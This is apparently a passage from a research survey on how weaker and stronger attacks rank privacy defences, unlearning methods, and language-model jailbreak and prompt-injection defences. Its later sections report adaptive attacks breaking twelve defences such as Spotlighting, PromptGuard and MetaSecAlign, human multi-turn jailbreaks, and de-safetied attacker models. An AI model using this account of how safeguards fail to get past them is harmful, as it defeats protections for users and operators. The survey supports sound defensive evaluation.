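Naderloui and colleagues tested the close pair again with a new per-example attack called RULI. It fits curves of any shape and compares models that unlearned a record with models that went through unlearning but were never trained on that record. RULI also targets vulnerable records, those that LiRA can easily identify in an ordinary trained model.

One experiment used a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, on the TinyImageNet image collection. Naderloui and colleagues ran both RULI and a population attack on 500 images at a time, half forgotten and half never seen. The table gives each attack's accuracy.

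| Images under attack | SCRUB, population | SPARSITY, population | SCRUB, RULI | SPARSITY, RULI | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, forgotten on their own | 52.4% | 55.1% | 61.5% | 56.0% | Reversed |
| Vulnerable, forgotten along with ordinary images | 56.2% | 54.7% | 63.6% | 57.0% | Kept |
| Random | 49.8% | 52.8% | 57.0% | 54.4% | Reversed |

SPARSITY always looks safer than SCRUB under RULI, but SCRUB looks safer under the population attack in two cases out of three. The gap between the two attacks' results is 7 to 9 points for SCRUB and 1 to 2 for SPARSITY. On the vulnerable images alone, SCRUB leads by 2.7 points under the population attack, which is less than the 8.2-point difference between the two methods' gaps, so the ranking reverses under RULI.

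With 500 images, though, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The population attack's leads of 2.7 and 3.0 points could easily be due to chance, and so could RULI's 2.6-point difference on random images. The population attack may have failed to rank the two methods at all, rather than ranking them wrongly, because both its scores were close to the floor of 50%.

The per-example attacks agree with each other better. Naderloui and colleagues ran RULI and their own version of U-LiRA on CIFAR-10, testing both attacks on random images from one class and on vulnerable images, and averaged ten runs. SCRUB leaked more than SPARSITY in all four comparisons. The difference was 3.6 points under U-LiRA with images from one class, and 11.1 points under RULI with vulnerable images.

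SPARSITY's advantage holds only for privacy, meaning that it reveals less about which images were in the training data. RULI separately tests whether an attacker can tell an unlearned model's output from a retrained model's. On the vulnerable images, the attacker was right 81% of the time for SPARSITY and 67% for SCRUB, so SCRUB came closer to what retraining would have produced. Protecting privacy and matching a retrained model are easy to confuse because a perfect method would do both.

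### Records that nobody asked to delete

A company that honours deletion requests still has to protect everyone else in the training data. Hayes and colleagues found that SCRUB and SPARSITY, the two methods that did best on the forget set, increased leakage for more than half of the retained records they examined. NegGrad+ increased it for nearly 70%.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui et al., 2026) compared five unlearning methods on this measure. Two of them, full retraining and SISA, are exact. SISA splits the data among several models so that only those that saw a deleted record need retraining. The other three were SPARSITY, SCRUB and gradient ascent, which resembles NegGrad. The ML-Leaks attack queried only the unlearned model, while the stronger TC-UMIA compared the outputs of the original and unlearned models. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu et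 al., 2025) explains that this comparison helps because unlearning barely changes a model's confidence on the records it keeps but shifts its confidence on records it never saw.

Both are population attacks, so this comparison keeps the single rule and changes what the attacker can see. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two attacks ranked all five methods identically. On TinyImageNet, three of the ten pairs changed order. SPARSITY went from second safest to second most exposed, because its gap was 12.5 points and SCRUB's was 3.7. Retraining, the standard that every other method tries to match for forgotten records, exposed retained records most in all three collections. These scores are the share of retained records that the attack labels correctly, and they do not account for false alarms.

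For the forgotten records, the order depended much more on the attack. A simple attack runs ML-Leaks separately on the original and unlearned models, and labels a record forgotten if it looks like a member in the first and a non-member in the second. Fu and colleagues measure success with F1, which combines missed records and false alarms. On CIFAR-100, the simple attack and TC-UMIA ordered eight of the ten pairs differently. SISA looked safest under the simple attack, with a score of 28%, and most exposed under TC-UMIA, with 85%.

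A high score here means something different from a high score in Hayes and colleagues' game. An attacker who can compare both models looks for records that the two models treat differently, and thorough removal makes that difference larger. Fu and colleagues give this as the reason TC-UMIA does better against exact methods. The attack can reveal that someone's record was in the original training data even if the new model has kept nothing of it.

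### Why the order may have held

Hayes and colleagues do not explain why the two attacks agreed. One possible reason, which is an inference and not their finding, is that the seven methods differed mainly in how much of a trace they left. The difficulty of the images may have hidden that trace from the population attack, but this difficulty did not depend on the method, because the images were the same for all seven.

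A simple model shows how this would work. Suppose that log-odds for unseen images vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 2, and for the same image from one trained model to the next with a standard deviation of 1. An unlearning method leaves every forgotten image's log-odds higher by an amount *d*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, the best accuracy for each kind of attack is:

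one cut-off for all images: Φ(*d*/(2√5))

one cut-off per image: Φ(*d*/2)

The √5 combines the two sources of variation, since 2² + 1² = 5. A method with *d* = 0.5 scores about 54% under the single cut-off and 60% under separate ones. A method with *d* = 1 scores about 59% and 69%. Both attacks rank the methods in the same order, but the per-image attack has about 2.2 times the advantage, which is within the range that Hayes and colleagues found. The model doesn't explain why the attacks did equally well before unlearning, so it covers only the period afterwards.

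The ranking is no longer reliable if a method treats records unevenly. Suppose a third method raises the log-odds of half the forgotten images by 1 and lowers those of the other half by 1. The changes nearly cancel out for a single cut-off, which is right about 51% of the time at best, while separate cut-offs reach 69%. With a single cut-off, this method looks safer than the one with *d* = 0.5, although it leaks more.

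Real methods treat records unevenly. Every method that Hayes and colleagues tested made some forgotten images easier to identify than before. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that methods such as SCRUB, which average their updates over batches of easy and hard images, do not change the hard ones enough. That could be why SCRUB had the larger gap in their tests. A study of privacy defences, which work in more varied ways, also found that their ranking changed under a stronger attack.

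Uneven treatment matters for anyone who uses the low-compute attack to decide which methods to test with a more compute-intensive one. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) did this with 18 methods in *Deep Unlearn*, running a population attack on all of them and U-LiRA only on those that withstood it. Two little-known entries from a 2023 unlearning competition, Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, withstood both. The screen saves a great deal of computing, and a method that fails it does leak. But Cadet and colleagues also used the population attack's success to choose each method's settings, which favors settings that defeat a single rule. In the simple model, a screen that passes only methods scoring below 53% would keep the uneven method and reject the one with *d* = 0.5, which leaks less.

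## Average leakage and the most exposed records: tests of privacy defences

The unlearning tests gave each method a single score, averaged over all the records under attack. This average can hide the fact that one person's data leaks completely, and a method with a better average can be worse for that person. The best evidence of this comes from tests of privacy defences, which change how a developer trains a model or releases its answers to prevent membership inference from the start.

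Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, tested five of these defences. They illustrate the problem with an absurd defence called "name and shame". Suppose a developer trains a perfectly private model on a dataset *D*, but always publishes one person's record alongside it. An attacker is certain about that person and can only guess about everyone else, so for everyone else the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. If |*D*| is the number of records, the average over all of them obeys:

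true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + 1/|*D*|

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack's true positive rate is at most 0.3% with 500 records and 0.102% with 50,000. Guessing would give 0.1%. The defence looks better as the dataset grows, although the person it exposes is no safer.

Aerni and colleagues give a second example on a conference poster. One defence leaks 2% of everyone's data, including yours. Another leaks 1% on average but 100% of yours. The average makes the second defence look twice as private. If the strong score is the leakage of your own data, the gaps between the average and the strong score are 0 points for the first defence and 99 for the second. The gaps differ by far more than the second defence's 1-point lead, so the strong score reverses the ranking.

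### Measuring the risk to one record

Real models also leak unevenly. Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 models on CIFAR-10, the photo collection from the unlearning tests, and measured the attack's success on individual photos. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for the most exposed photo.

Measuring the false-alarm rate for a single photo takes many models because each model allows only one guess about that photo. If a photo is missing from half of the 20,000 models, an attacker has 10,000 chances to raise a false alarm, and a rate of 0.1% means ten false alarms. With 64 models, the attacker would have only 32 chances, too few to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. An average across records is much easier to measure because each model allows a guess about every record.

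Few developers could train 20,000 models for every defence they consider. Aerni and colleagues therefore use canaries, records that an auditor plants in the training data to attack later. The auditor pools guesses about many canaries that should be about equally exposed, instead of making many guesses about one very exposed record. With 500 canaries, 64 models provide 32,000 guesses. If each canary is missing from half of the models, 16,000 of those guesses can produce a false alarm, which is enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

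The canaries for CIFAR-10 are mislabelled photos. A model is unlikely to call a photo of a frog a truck unless it has memorised that label, so its confidence in "truck" shows whether it was trained on the photo. The auditor calculates the true positive rate over the canaries alone, so thousands of ordinary photos can't dilute it.

The method understates the worst risk if some real record is more exposed than the canaries. The right canary also depends on the defence, and Aerni and colleagues advise auditors to imitate the data most vulnerable under the defence they are testing. For example, mislabelled canaries would be a poor choice for a training method that ignores labels.

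### Five defences, two orders

The five defences work in different ways. Two of them act on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a record's correct label, or on its confidence.

| Defence | How it works | What changed in the stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Trains the model to be less confident, and disguises its confidence scores when it answers | Records and attack |
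| RelaxLoss | Keeps training from pushing the loss on members far below the loss on other records | Records |
| SELENA | Trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on their answers about records they did not see | Records |
| DFKD (data-free knowledge distillation) | Trains one model on the private data, then trains another on the first model's answers to artificial images | Records |
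| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR version) | Learns to describe images without using their labels, then trains a small classifier on the descriptions | Records and attack |

DFKD looked the most private of the five defences on average. But on the canaries, the attack identified 72.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and only one defence did worse. This is probably because the final model, though never trained on private photos, is trained to match the outputs of a model that has memorised many of them.

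The five defences form ten pairs, and five of those pairs changed order between the two tests. That is an inversion rate of 50% and a Kendall's tau of 0, so the average scores predicted the order on canaries no better than chance. Three of the inversions involve DFKD, which ranked above three defences on average scores but below them on canaries. Ten pairs are too few to estimate how often defences in general change order this way.

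The stronger test used different records and, for some defences, a different attack. Aerni and colleagues used LiRA, the per-example attack from the unlearning tests, in both tests of RelaxLoss, SELENA and DFKD, so any reversal among these three comes from the choice of records. At least one pair must have reversed, because DFKD looked safer than both RelaxLoss and SELENA on average, but only one of the five defences did worse than DFKD on canaries. Averaging alone can therefore reverse a ranking, even with a strong attack.

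Inversions that involve HAMP or self-supervised learning may have either cause. The standard attack, which relies on the confidence scores that HAMP disguises, has a true positive rate of only 2.1% against HAMP. But HAMP leaves the model's choice of class unchanged. If the model calls the mislabelled frog a truck, an attacker can conclude, without seeing any confidence score, that it probably trained on that canary. The 2.1% reflects how well HAMP hides confidence scores, so it is a poor guide to how much the model has memorised.

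An earlier study, *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020), used a better attack but still reported an average score. It retested two defences whose developers had reported attack accuracies close to the 50% floor. Adversarial regularisation trains a model to do its task while fooling an attacker, and MemGuard adds noise to a trained model's outputs. The developers had attacked them with neural networks, while Song and Mittal used simple cut-offs, set separately for each class, on measures such as the model's confidence.

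On Texas100, a collection of hospital records, attack accuracy rose from 51.0% to 58.6% against adversarial regularisation and from 50.3% to 74.2% against MemGuard, so MemGuard went from 0.7 points ahead to 15.6 points behind. The original scores came from two separate papers and were both near chance, so the weak attacks may not have ranked the defences, but a developer who trusted those scores would have picked the defence that leaked more.

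### DP-SGD as a baseline

Aerni and colleagues compared the five defences with two baselines that use DP-SGD, the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy. At each training step, DP-SGD calculates how each record would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size and adds random noise to the sum of the changes. A mislabelled photo tends to produce a larger change than an ordinary photo, so the limit reduces its influence more.

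Papers on new defences often compare them with DP-SGD models that have strict guarantees and poor accuracy. Aerni and colleagues instead tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and accepted an ε too large to guarantee anything useful. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an ε of 1 limits an attack's true positive rate to about 0.27% (ignoring δ). Once ε exceeds about 6.9, this limit is above 100% and has no effect.

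When Aerni and colleagues attacked the canaries, DP-SGD did better than all the other defences at comparable accuracy, even though its formal guarantee was too weak to count in its favour. A developer who excluded it for that reason would have missed the best option available, although a better attack might reveal more leakage from the DP-SGD models too.

Other studies are less favourable to differential privacy. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) cites studies in which ordinary techniques against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) balanced privacy and accuracy better than differential privacy did. In the paper's own tests, these techniques considerably weakened LiRA without making the models less accurate. But they place no fixed limit on one record's influence, so good results over a whole dataset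 don't establish how well they protect its most unusual records.

### When an average is the right target

A developer who wants to expose as few people as possible has a good reason to use an average. The true positive rate multiplied by the number of people in the training data gives the expected number of members an attacker identifies. A defence that allows a 4% true positive rate exposes 2,000 of 50,000 members, whereas name and shame exposes one. If every exposure does equal harm, name and shame is better. Counting people instead of quoting a percentage also stops a defence from looking better merely because the dataset has grown.

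The case for judging a defence by the worst-off person is that privacy is owed to individuals. A patient whose record leaks is not helped by the safety of 49,999 others. Exposure may also harm some people more than others, since someone with a rare disease may have both an unusual record and more to lose. Differential privacy is consistent with this view because its guarantee covers every record. A hospital that promises each patient confidentiality should therefore rank defences by how well they protect the most exposed records, while a regulator estimating the total number of exposures could reasonably use the average.

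An average is also easier to reproduce. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the set of records LiRA marks as vulnerable at a very low false positive rate changes a lot from one training run to the next. Ranking records by their likelihood ratios was more stable, but the top few still varied. A developer therefore can't rely on a single run to find the people who need extra protection. Canaries partly avoid this, since the auditor chooses them in advance and doesn't have to find the most exposed real record.

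Jebreel and Sánchez also object that most tests use equal numbers of members and non-members, although members are usually a small part of the population in practice. With equal numbers, if an attack has a 4% true positive rate and a 0.1% false positive rate, about 98% of the records it labels as members are members. If only one person in 100 is a member, that share falls to 29%. For a record with a 99.9% true positive rate and the same false positive rate, the share would still be 91%. The objection therefore weakens claims about the average record much more than claims about the most exposed one.

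Testers usually measure even a single record's risk as an average over models trained on different datasets, although that risk depends on who else is in the data. A 95-year-old patient may stand out in a maternity hospital's records but not in a nursing home's. *Lost in the Averages* (2024) proposes measuring the risk for the dataset that a developer actually used. It finds that the usual method wrongly classifies a substantial number of records as low risk.

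Song and Mittal recommend reporting both the overall result and the risk to individual records. If the two results favour different defences, the developer still has to decide whether to prioritise lowering the average risk or protecting the most exposed records.

### Audits with few training runs

Even 64 models are too many to train for routine checks of a large system. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) identifies retraining as the main obstacle to large-scale privacy audits. An audit that avoids retraining can still help in choosing between methods if it ranks them in the same order as an audit with retraining would.

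*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested an audit that needs only the finished model and its losses on training and test records. The auditor finds the loss that only 0.1% of training records exceed, then counts how many test records exceed it. Suppose 20% do. Both groups come from the same population, so about 20% of the training records would probably have exceeded it too if the model had not trained on them. Training must have pulled the losses of nearly all those records below that level, and records with such a large drop are the ones LiRA tends to catch.

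Across 37 combinations of model design and image collection, a straight line fitted to these percentages predicted LiRA's true positive rate with a typical error of 3.6 points. The two methods also ranked the models similarly, with a Spearman's correlation between 0.915 and 0.950 within each of the four collections (1 means identical rankings). For the nine models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correlation of 0.950 means the two rankings ordered only two or three of the 36 pairs differently. The audit took a median of three seconds per model, while training the models for LiRA took a median of 20.6 hours on one processor.

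The absolute scores were less dependable. When Dodd and colleagues fitted the line on three collections and used it to predict results on the fourth, the typical error rose to 6.4 points. A developer comparing models on the same collection does not need the line and can rank them by the audit's raw percentages.

These 37 models are similar candidates, since all are image classifiers without a special privacy defence. Dodd and colleagues also trained 41 models with RelaxLoss at various strengths. As the defence made the losses on members and non-members more alike, the AUC became the better predictor. The AUC here is the chance that a random member has a lower loss than a random non-member. A developer comparing an undefended model with a strongly defended one may therefore need two statistics, whose raw values are not on the same scale.

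Both statistics describe the records as a whole, so one person's loss among 50,000 hardly changes either. An audit of this kind would therefore pass name and shame. The audit is a good way to rank similar models by average leakage, but Aerni and colleagues' results give no reason to expect the same ranking for the most exposed records.

Auditors can also use canaries with a single training run. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) describes a procedure that Steinke and colleagues introduced in 2023. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once, and then guesses which ones were included, with the option to skip uncertain cases. The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε.

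This saves a lot of computation but often gives a loose bound. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) shows that the bound can fall short of the true value even for the Gaussian mechanism, one of the basic tools of differential privacy. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) improves the bound by proving that, with enough training steps, the canaries' scores approach a bell curve.

A loose bound can still rank methods correctly if it is about equally loose for each one, but the bound from a one-run audit can also reach a maximum. If δ is zero, the chance of guessing one coin flip correctly is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). An auditor who guesses all 500 canaries correctly can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that ε is at least about 5.1. Two methods for which the auditor guesses every canary correctly get the same bound, even if one has a true ε of 8 and the other 20.

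The choice of canaries can also favour one defence over another. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests a defence that filters the training data, using 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 photos as canaries in a single run. The filter removes about 75% of the canaries, and the audit then finds much less leakage. The filter does protect the photos it removes, but it may leave in unusual records that are correctly labelled, such as that of a patient with a rare disease. The canary score would then overstate the filter's advantage over a defence that protects all unusual records.

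### Language models

Membership inference is harder on language models, which typically train on each of many millions of texts only once. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to run LiRA at this scale. Under typical training conditions, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Weaker attacks in earlier work often did no better than guessing, and scores that close to 0.5 cannot distinguish better defences from worse ones.

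The strength of an attack also depends on how many extra models an auditor can train. Hayes and colleagues compared LiRA with RMIA, which is designed to need few of them. RMIA had the higher AUC with four extra models (0.643 against 0.594), but LiRA had the higher AUC with 64 (0.678 against 0.658). An auditor who picks an attack in a small trial may therefore pick the weaker one for the full audit.

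Testing small models in place of large ones is another risky shortcut, because the order of model sizes by leakage in one training set-up is no guide to their order in another. When Hayes and colleagues trained all their models on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger ones leaked more. When they matched the amount of text to each model's size, the pattern disappeared. A model with 85 million parameters then had the highest AUC, at 0.699, and one with 489 million had the lowest, at 0.547.

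Dodd and colleagues found that the AUC of a simple loss attack predicted LiRA's true positive rate across five language models with a typical error of 1.8 points. For the largest model, the loss attack took about 5 processor-hours, compared with 932 for LiRA. But they trained these models on only about 524,000 texts, and Hayes and colleagues found that a model trained on that few leaked more than one trained on the usual number. It may be harder to tell models apart with the loss attack when they leak less.

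It also has to use the right statistic. On eight models from another family, Pythia, the AUC explained 86% of the variation in RMIA's results, while the statistic that had worked best for image classifiers explained 28%. The reference attack was a version of RMIA with only four extra models, because LiRA would have needed too much compute, so these results compare two fairly weak tests.

Auditors of fine-tuned language models can also plant canaries. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) generates them by sampling words from a language model more randomly than usual. The canaries have to balance being unusual against resembling the private data. Unusual canaries suit a test of the most exposed records, while canaries closer to the real data may better reassure users that data like theirs is safe.

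A language model can also reveal the text it was trained on, not just whether a text was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly labelled as members, 713 of which were members, and estimated how readily the model would reproduce each one from its opening words. Even for the easiest of the 713, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between the two risks, so the defence that best hides membership may not be the best at preventing a model from reciting its training data.

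## Attacks that were not designed for the defence

HAMP did well in the standard privacy test because that attack relied on the confidence scores that HAMP disguises. Jailbreak tests often have the same weakness. Developers usually run a static attack set, a fixed collection of prompts that worked on earlier models, against every candidate. Real attackers can do better because the defence is in place before they start, so they can study it and build an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence.

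A static set produces unequal gaps when some candidates do well on it for reasons that don't carry over to other attacks. Suppose one filter has learned the wording of 50 published jailbreaks, and blocks those and little else. Another recognises harmful requests however they are phrased, and blocks many new attacks but fewer of the 50. The first filter ranks higher on the static set, even though an attacker who writes new prompts can get past it more easily.

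### How tuning wears out a benchmark

This can happen without anyone cheating, because a team that tries several versions of its filter on a public benchmark and keeps the one that scores best is already tuning to that benchmark.

Suppose three teams build filters P, Q and R. New attacks succeed against them 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, and tuning to the benchmark does not change those rates. Q's team tunes a little and R's team tunes a lot. P's team starts tuning only at the end.

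| Benchmark score | P | Q | R | Order, safest first | Inversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 20% | 30% | 40% | P, Q, R | 0 of 3 |
| After one round | 20% | 18% | 25% | Q, P, R | 1 of 3 |
| After two rounds | 20% | 10% | 6% | R, Q, P | 3 of 3 |
| After many rounds | 0% | 0% | 0% | None | No order left |

After two rounds, the benchmark ranks the teams by how hard they tuned, and after many rounds it can't rank them because every score is at the bottom of the scale.

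### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers first met this problem with adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and broke six completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past thirteen more, although their developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

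Croce and Hein (2020) then combined several attacks into a standard suite called AutoAttack, which needs no adjustment for each defence. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case the accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported. The drops differed enough to change the ranking of some models. A training method called feature scattering had a reported accuracy of 60.6%, compared with 47.0% for an older method, adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, feature scattering fell to 36.6% and adversarial training to 44.0%.

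AutoAttack, a general suite of attacks, was strong enough to expose many weak defences without being tailored to each one. Language models have no equivalent yet. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes its own automated attacks as promising but less reliable than those available for images.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences for language models. Some protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and others against prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material that the system reads. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. Where they tested a defence on several models, the table gives the result for Gemini-2.5 Pro.

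| Type of defence | What it does | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or markings to the prompt | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | Checks text with a separate detector | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
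| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't foresee | MELON 89%, Data Sentinel over 80% |

The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign, the reported rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks and may come across planted instructions. The figure for Data Sentinel differs slightly from the rest because it measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's.

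Knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. Against MELON running on Llama-3.3 70B, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

A defence can also fail against fixed attacks it was not designed for. RPO, for example, adds a safety prompt that its developers optimised against earlier attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested it against five published attacks on two models and found that it cut their success by only 2.2% on average. The prompt may work better on other models.

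### Whether the order survived

The twelve rates don't form a ranking, because Nasr and colleagues kept each defence's original benchmark, and they warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable. However, seven of the defences were tested on AgentDojo under the same conditions, with the same static attack and the same automated search. The search was adaptive, meaning that it revised its attempts based on the defended system's responses. The table gives the success rates of both attacks for three of the four underlying models.

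| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro, static | Gemini-2.5 Pro, adaptive | Llama-3.3 70B, static | Llama-3.3 70B, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 35% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 25% | 100% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 35% | 99% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 33% | 82% | 0% | 56% |
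| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 31% | 94% | 0% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 23% | 95% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 1% | 61% | 0% | 49% |

Counting "no defence" as a candidate, there are 28 pairs per model. Excluding ties, the static and adaptive attacks rank 22 of 25 pairs in the same order for Gemini (a 12% inversion rate) and 16 of 25 for Llama (a 36% inversion rate). For MetaSecAlign, which is both a defence and a model that other defences can protect, they rank 14 of 23 in the same order (a 39% inversion rate). GPT-5 Mini has no static order to compare because the static attack never worked on it, with or without a defence. The adaptive attack's success rates on it range from 47% to 81%.

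The adaptive scores have the opposite problem. All three reversals for Gemini are among Prompt Sandwiching, PromptGuard and Model Armor, which score 95%, 94% and 90%. The test has 80 tasks, so the largest of these differences is four tasks, and chance could easily account for it. The search also gives quite different results from one run to the next, and Nasr and colleagues ran it once per task. The strong test therefore gives no dependable order for these three defences, so the reversals don't show that the weak test ranked them wrongly.

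For Llama, four of the nine reversals involve Model Armor. Under the static attack, it looks slightly worse than Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, Protect AI and MELON, but the adaptive attack succeeds against it 12 to 18 percentage points less often than against the other four. That advantage is probably real, whereas the static differences, of 2 to 10 points on 80 tasks, could be chance, so the static attack failed to separate these defences more than it misranked them.

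The static scores did point to the best defence, PIGuard, which had the lowest static score, or shared it, on every model, and the lowest adaptive score on three of the four. This fits poorly with a remark by Nasr and colleagues that defences with near-zero scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign fits the remark, with 1% under the static attack and 99% under the adaptive one. But with Gemini, the two defences that scored 0% under the static attack also held up best under the adaptive one. With PIGuard, however, Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

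The clearest case of a defence that gained mainly on known attacks is MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist standard injection templates. The training cut the static attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the adaptive attack's only from 100% to 96%. Both tests correctly rank the trained model as safer, but a developer who took the 30-point drop as a measure of protection would have adopted a defence that makes almost no difference to a determined attacker.

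Some attackers will try less hard than this. The search could make up to 800 queries per task, and it had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider might not. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. If a company mostly expects people to paste in jailbreaks they found online, a recent static set may be close to the real threat, which would make its ranking the relevant one.

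### Human attackers

People are still better than programs at some of this work. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues compared six automated attacks with experienced red-teamers, who had up to 30 minutes per attempt to get a harmful answer to each of 240 requests.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the six | People |
|---|---|---|---|
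| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |

RR, LAT and DERTA keep the same order in all three columns. The order of RR and LAT may be luck, since they differed by one request out of 240 under the best automated attack, but by 24 points under human attack. CYGNET drops from first place to second. But its automated scores come from its developers' paper, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human results. People could also send several messages, while the automated attacks were limited to one, so both the attacker and the form of the attack changed.

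The time people needed to break a defence can't substitute for their success rate, because ranking the four defences by time instead of success reverses the order of three of the six pairs. Successful attacks took 17.3 minutes on average against LAT, 16.5 against CYGNET, 13.9 against RR and 12.6 against DERTA.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Because the participants' combined success rate was 100% against every defence, it can't be used to rank the defences. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

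The share of submissions that succeeded is not at the ceiling, but it is a poor measure of a defence. Nasr and colleagues compared defended and undefended versions of the same task in 30 cases, covering five defences and several models. In 17 of them, submissions succeeded more often with the defence. On Gemini-2.5 Flash, for example, the rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers. A more likely explanation is that different people attempted the two versions, and that those who had succeeded kept submitting shorter prompts because the prizes rewarded brevity.

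### More capable attackers

In the comparisons so far, the stronger attack has also been a different kind of attack. The results differ when the attacker becomes more capable but uses the same approach.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as attackers after removing their training to refuse such work. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target on 50 harmful requests, using four attack methods that imitate human persuasion and up to 25 tries per request. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break.

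For each target they fitted a curve to the success rate:

log-odds of success = *k* × (log-odds of attacker's exam score − log-odds of target's exam score) + *b*

The number *b* sets the success rate when the attacker and the target are equally capable, and *k* sets how fast success rises with the attacker's ability. Among the 22 open-weight targets, *k* ranges from 0.97 to 2.31, so a better attacker raises the odds of success by a larger factor for some targets than for others, which can change their order. Replacing an attacker that scores 21% on the exam with one that scores 62% multiplies the odds by about 6 for one target and about 66 for another. If *k* were the same for every target, the factor would be the same too, and the order could not change.

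Panfilov and colleagues did not test whether the order of the targets holds, but their fitted curves allow an estimate. Between the 21% attacker and the 62% attacker, the strongest in the study, about 24 of the 231 pairs of targets swap order, an inversion rate of 10%. Spearman's correlation between the two orders is about 0.93. The six safest targets under the weak attacker are also the six safest under the strong one. Even very unequal gaps reverse few pairs because the targets differ so much, with predicted success rates from about 2% to 84% under the weak attacker.

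When a weak attacker ranks models in the wrong order, it tends to make the more capable ones look too safe. The curves predict that the weak attacker succeeds against Qwen-2.5-72B 27% of the time and against the much less capable Vicuna-7B 52% of the time, while the strong attacker succeeds 94% and 93% of the time. Qwen's 25-point lead came from being more capable than the weak attacker. If every target is far more capable than the attacker, success rates approach zero, and a company that keeps using last year's attacking model on new candidates will gradually lose the ability to rank them.

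The 10% is probably an underestimate. Fitted curves smooth out the chance variation that 50 requests would produce, and they fit some early Llama models badly. The relationship between ability and success reappeared when Panfilov and colleagues ran one of the four methods on a second set of requests, on which the attackers succeeded more often. But they tested no new method, so the result applies to attackers who get better at one style of attack, not to those who invent another.

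### A different family of attack

A change in the style of attack can reverse the safety ranking of the same kind of models. Luo and Han tried 19 attacks on six models, with 100 harmful goals and equal numbers of queries within each family of attacks. Llama 2 was safer than Llama 3 under 14 attacks, less safe under four and equally safe under one. A published attack called Adaptive, which Luo and Han reused unchanged, achieved 2% of the goals on Llama 2 and 100% on Llama 3. Another attack, DSN, achieved 97% on Llama 2 and 30% on Llama 3.

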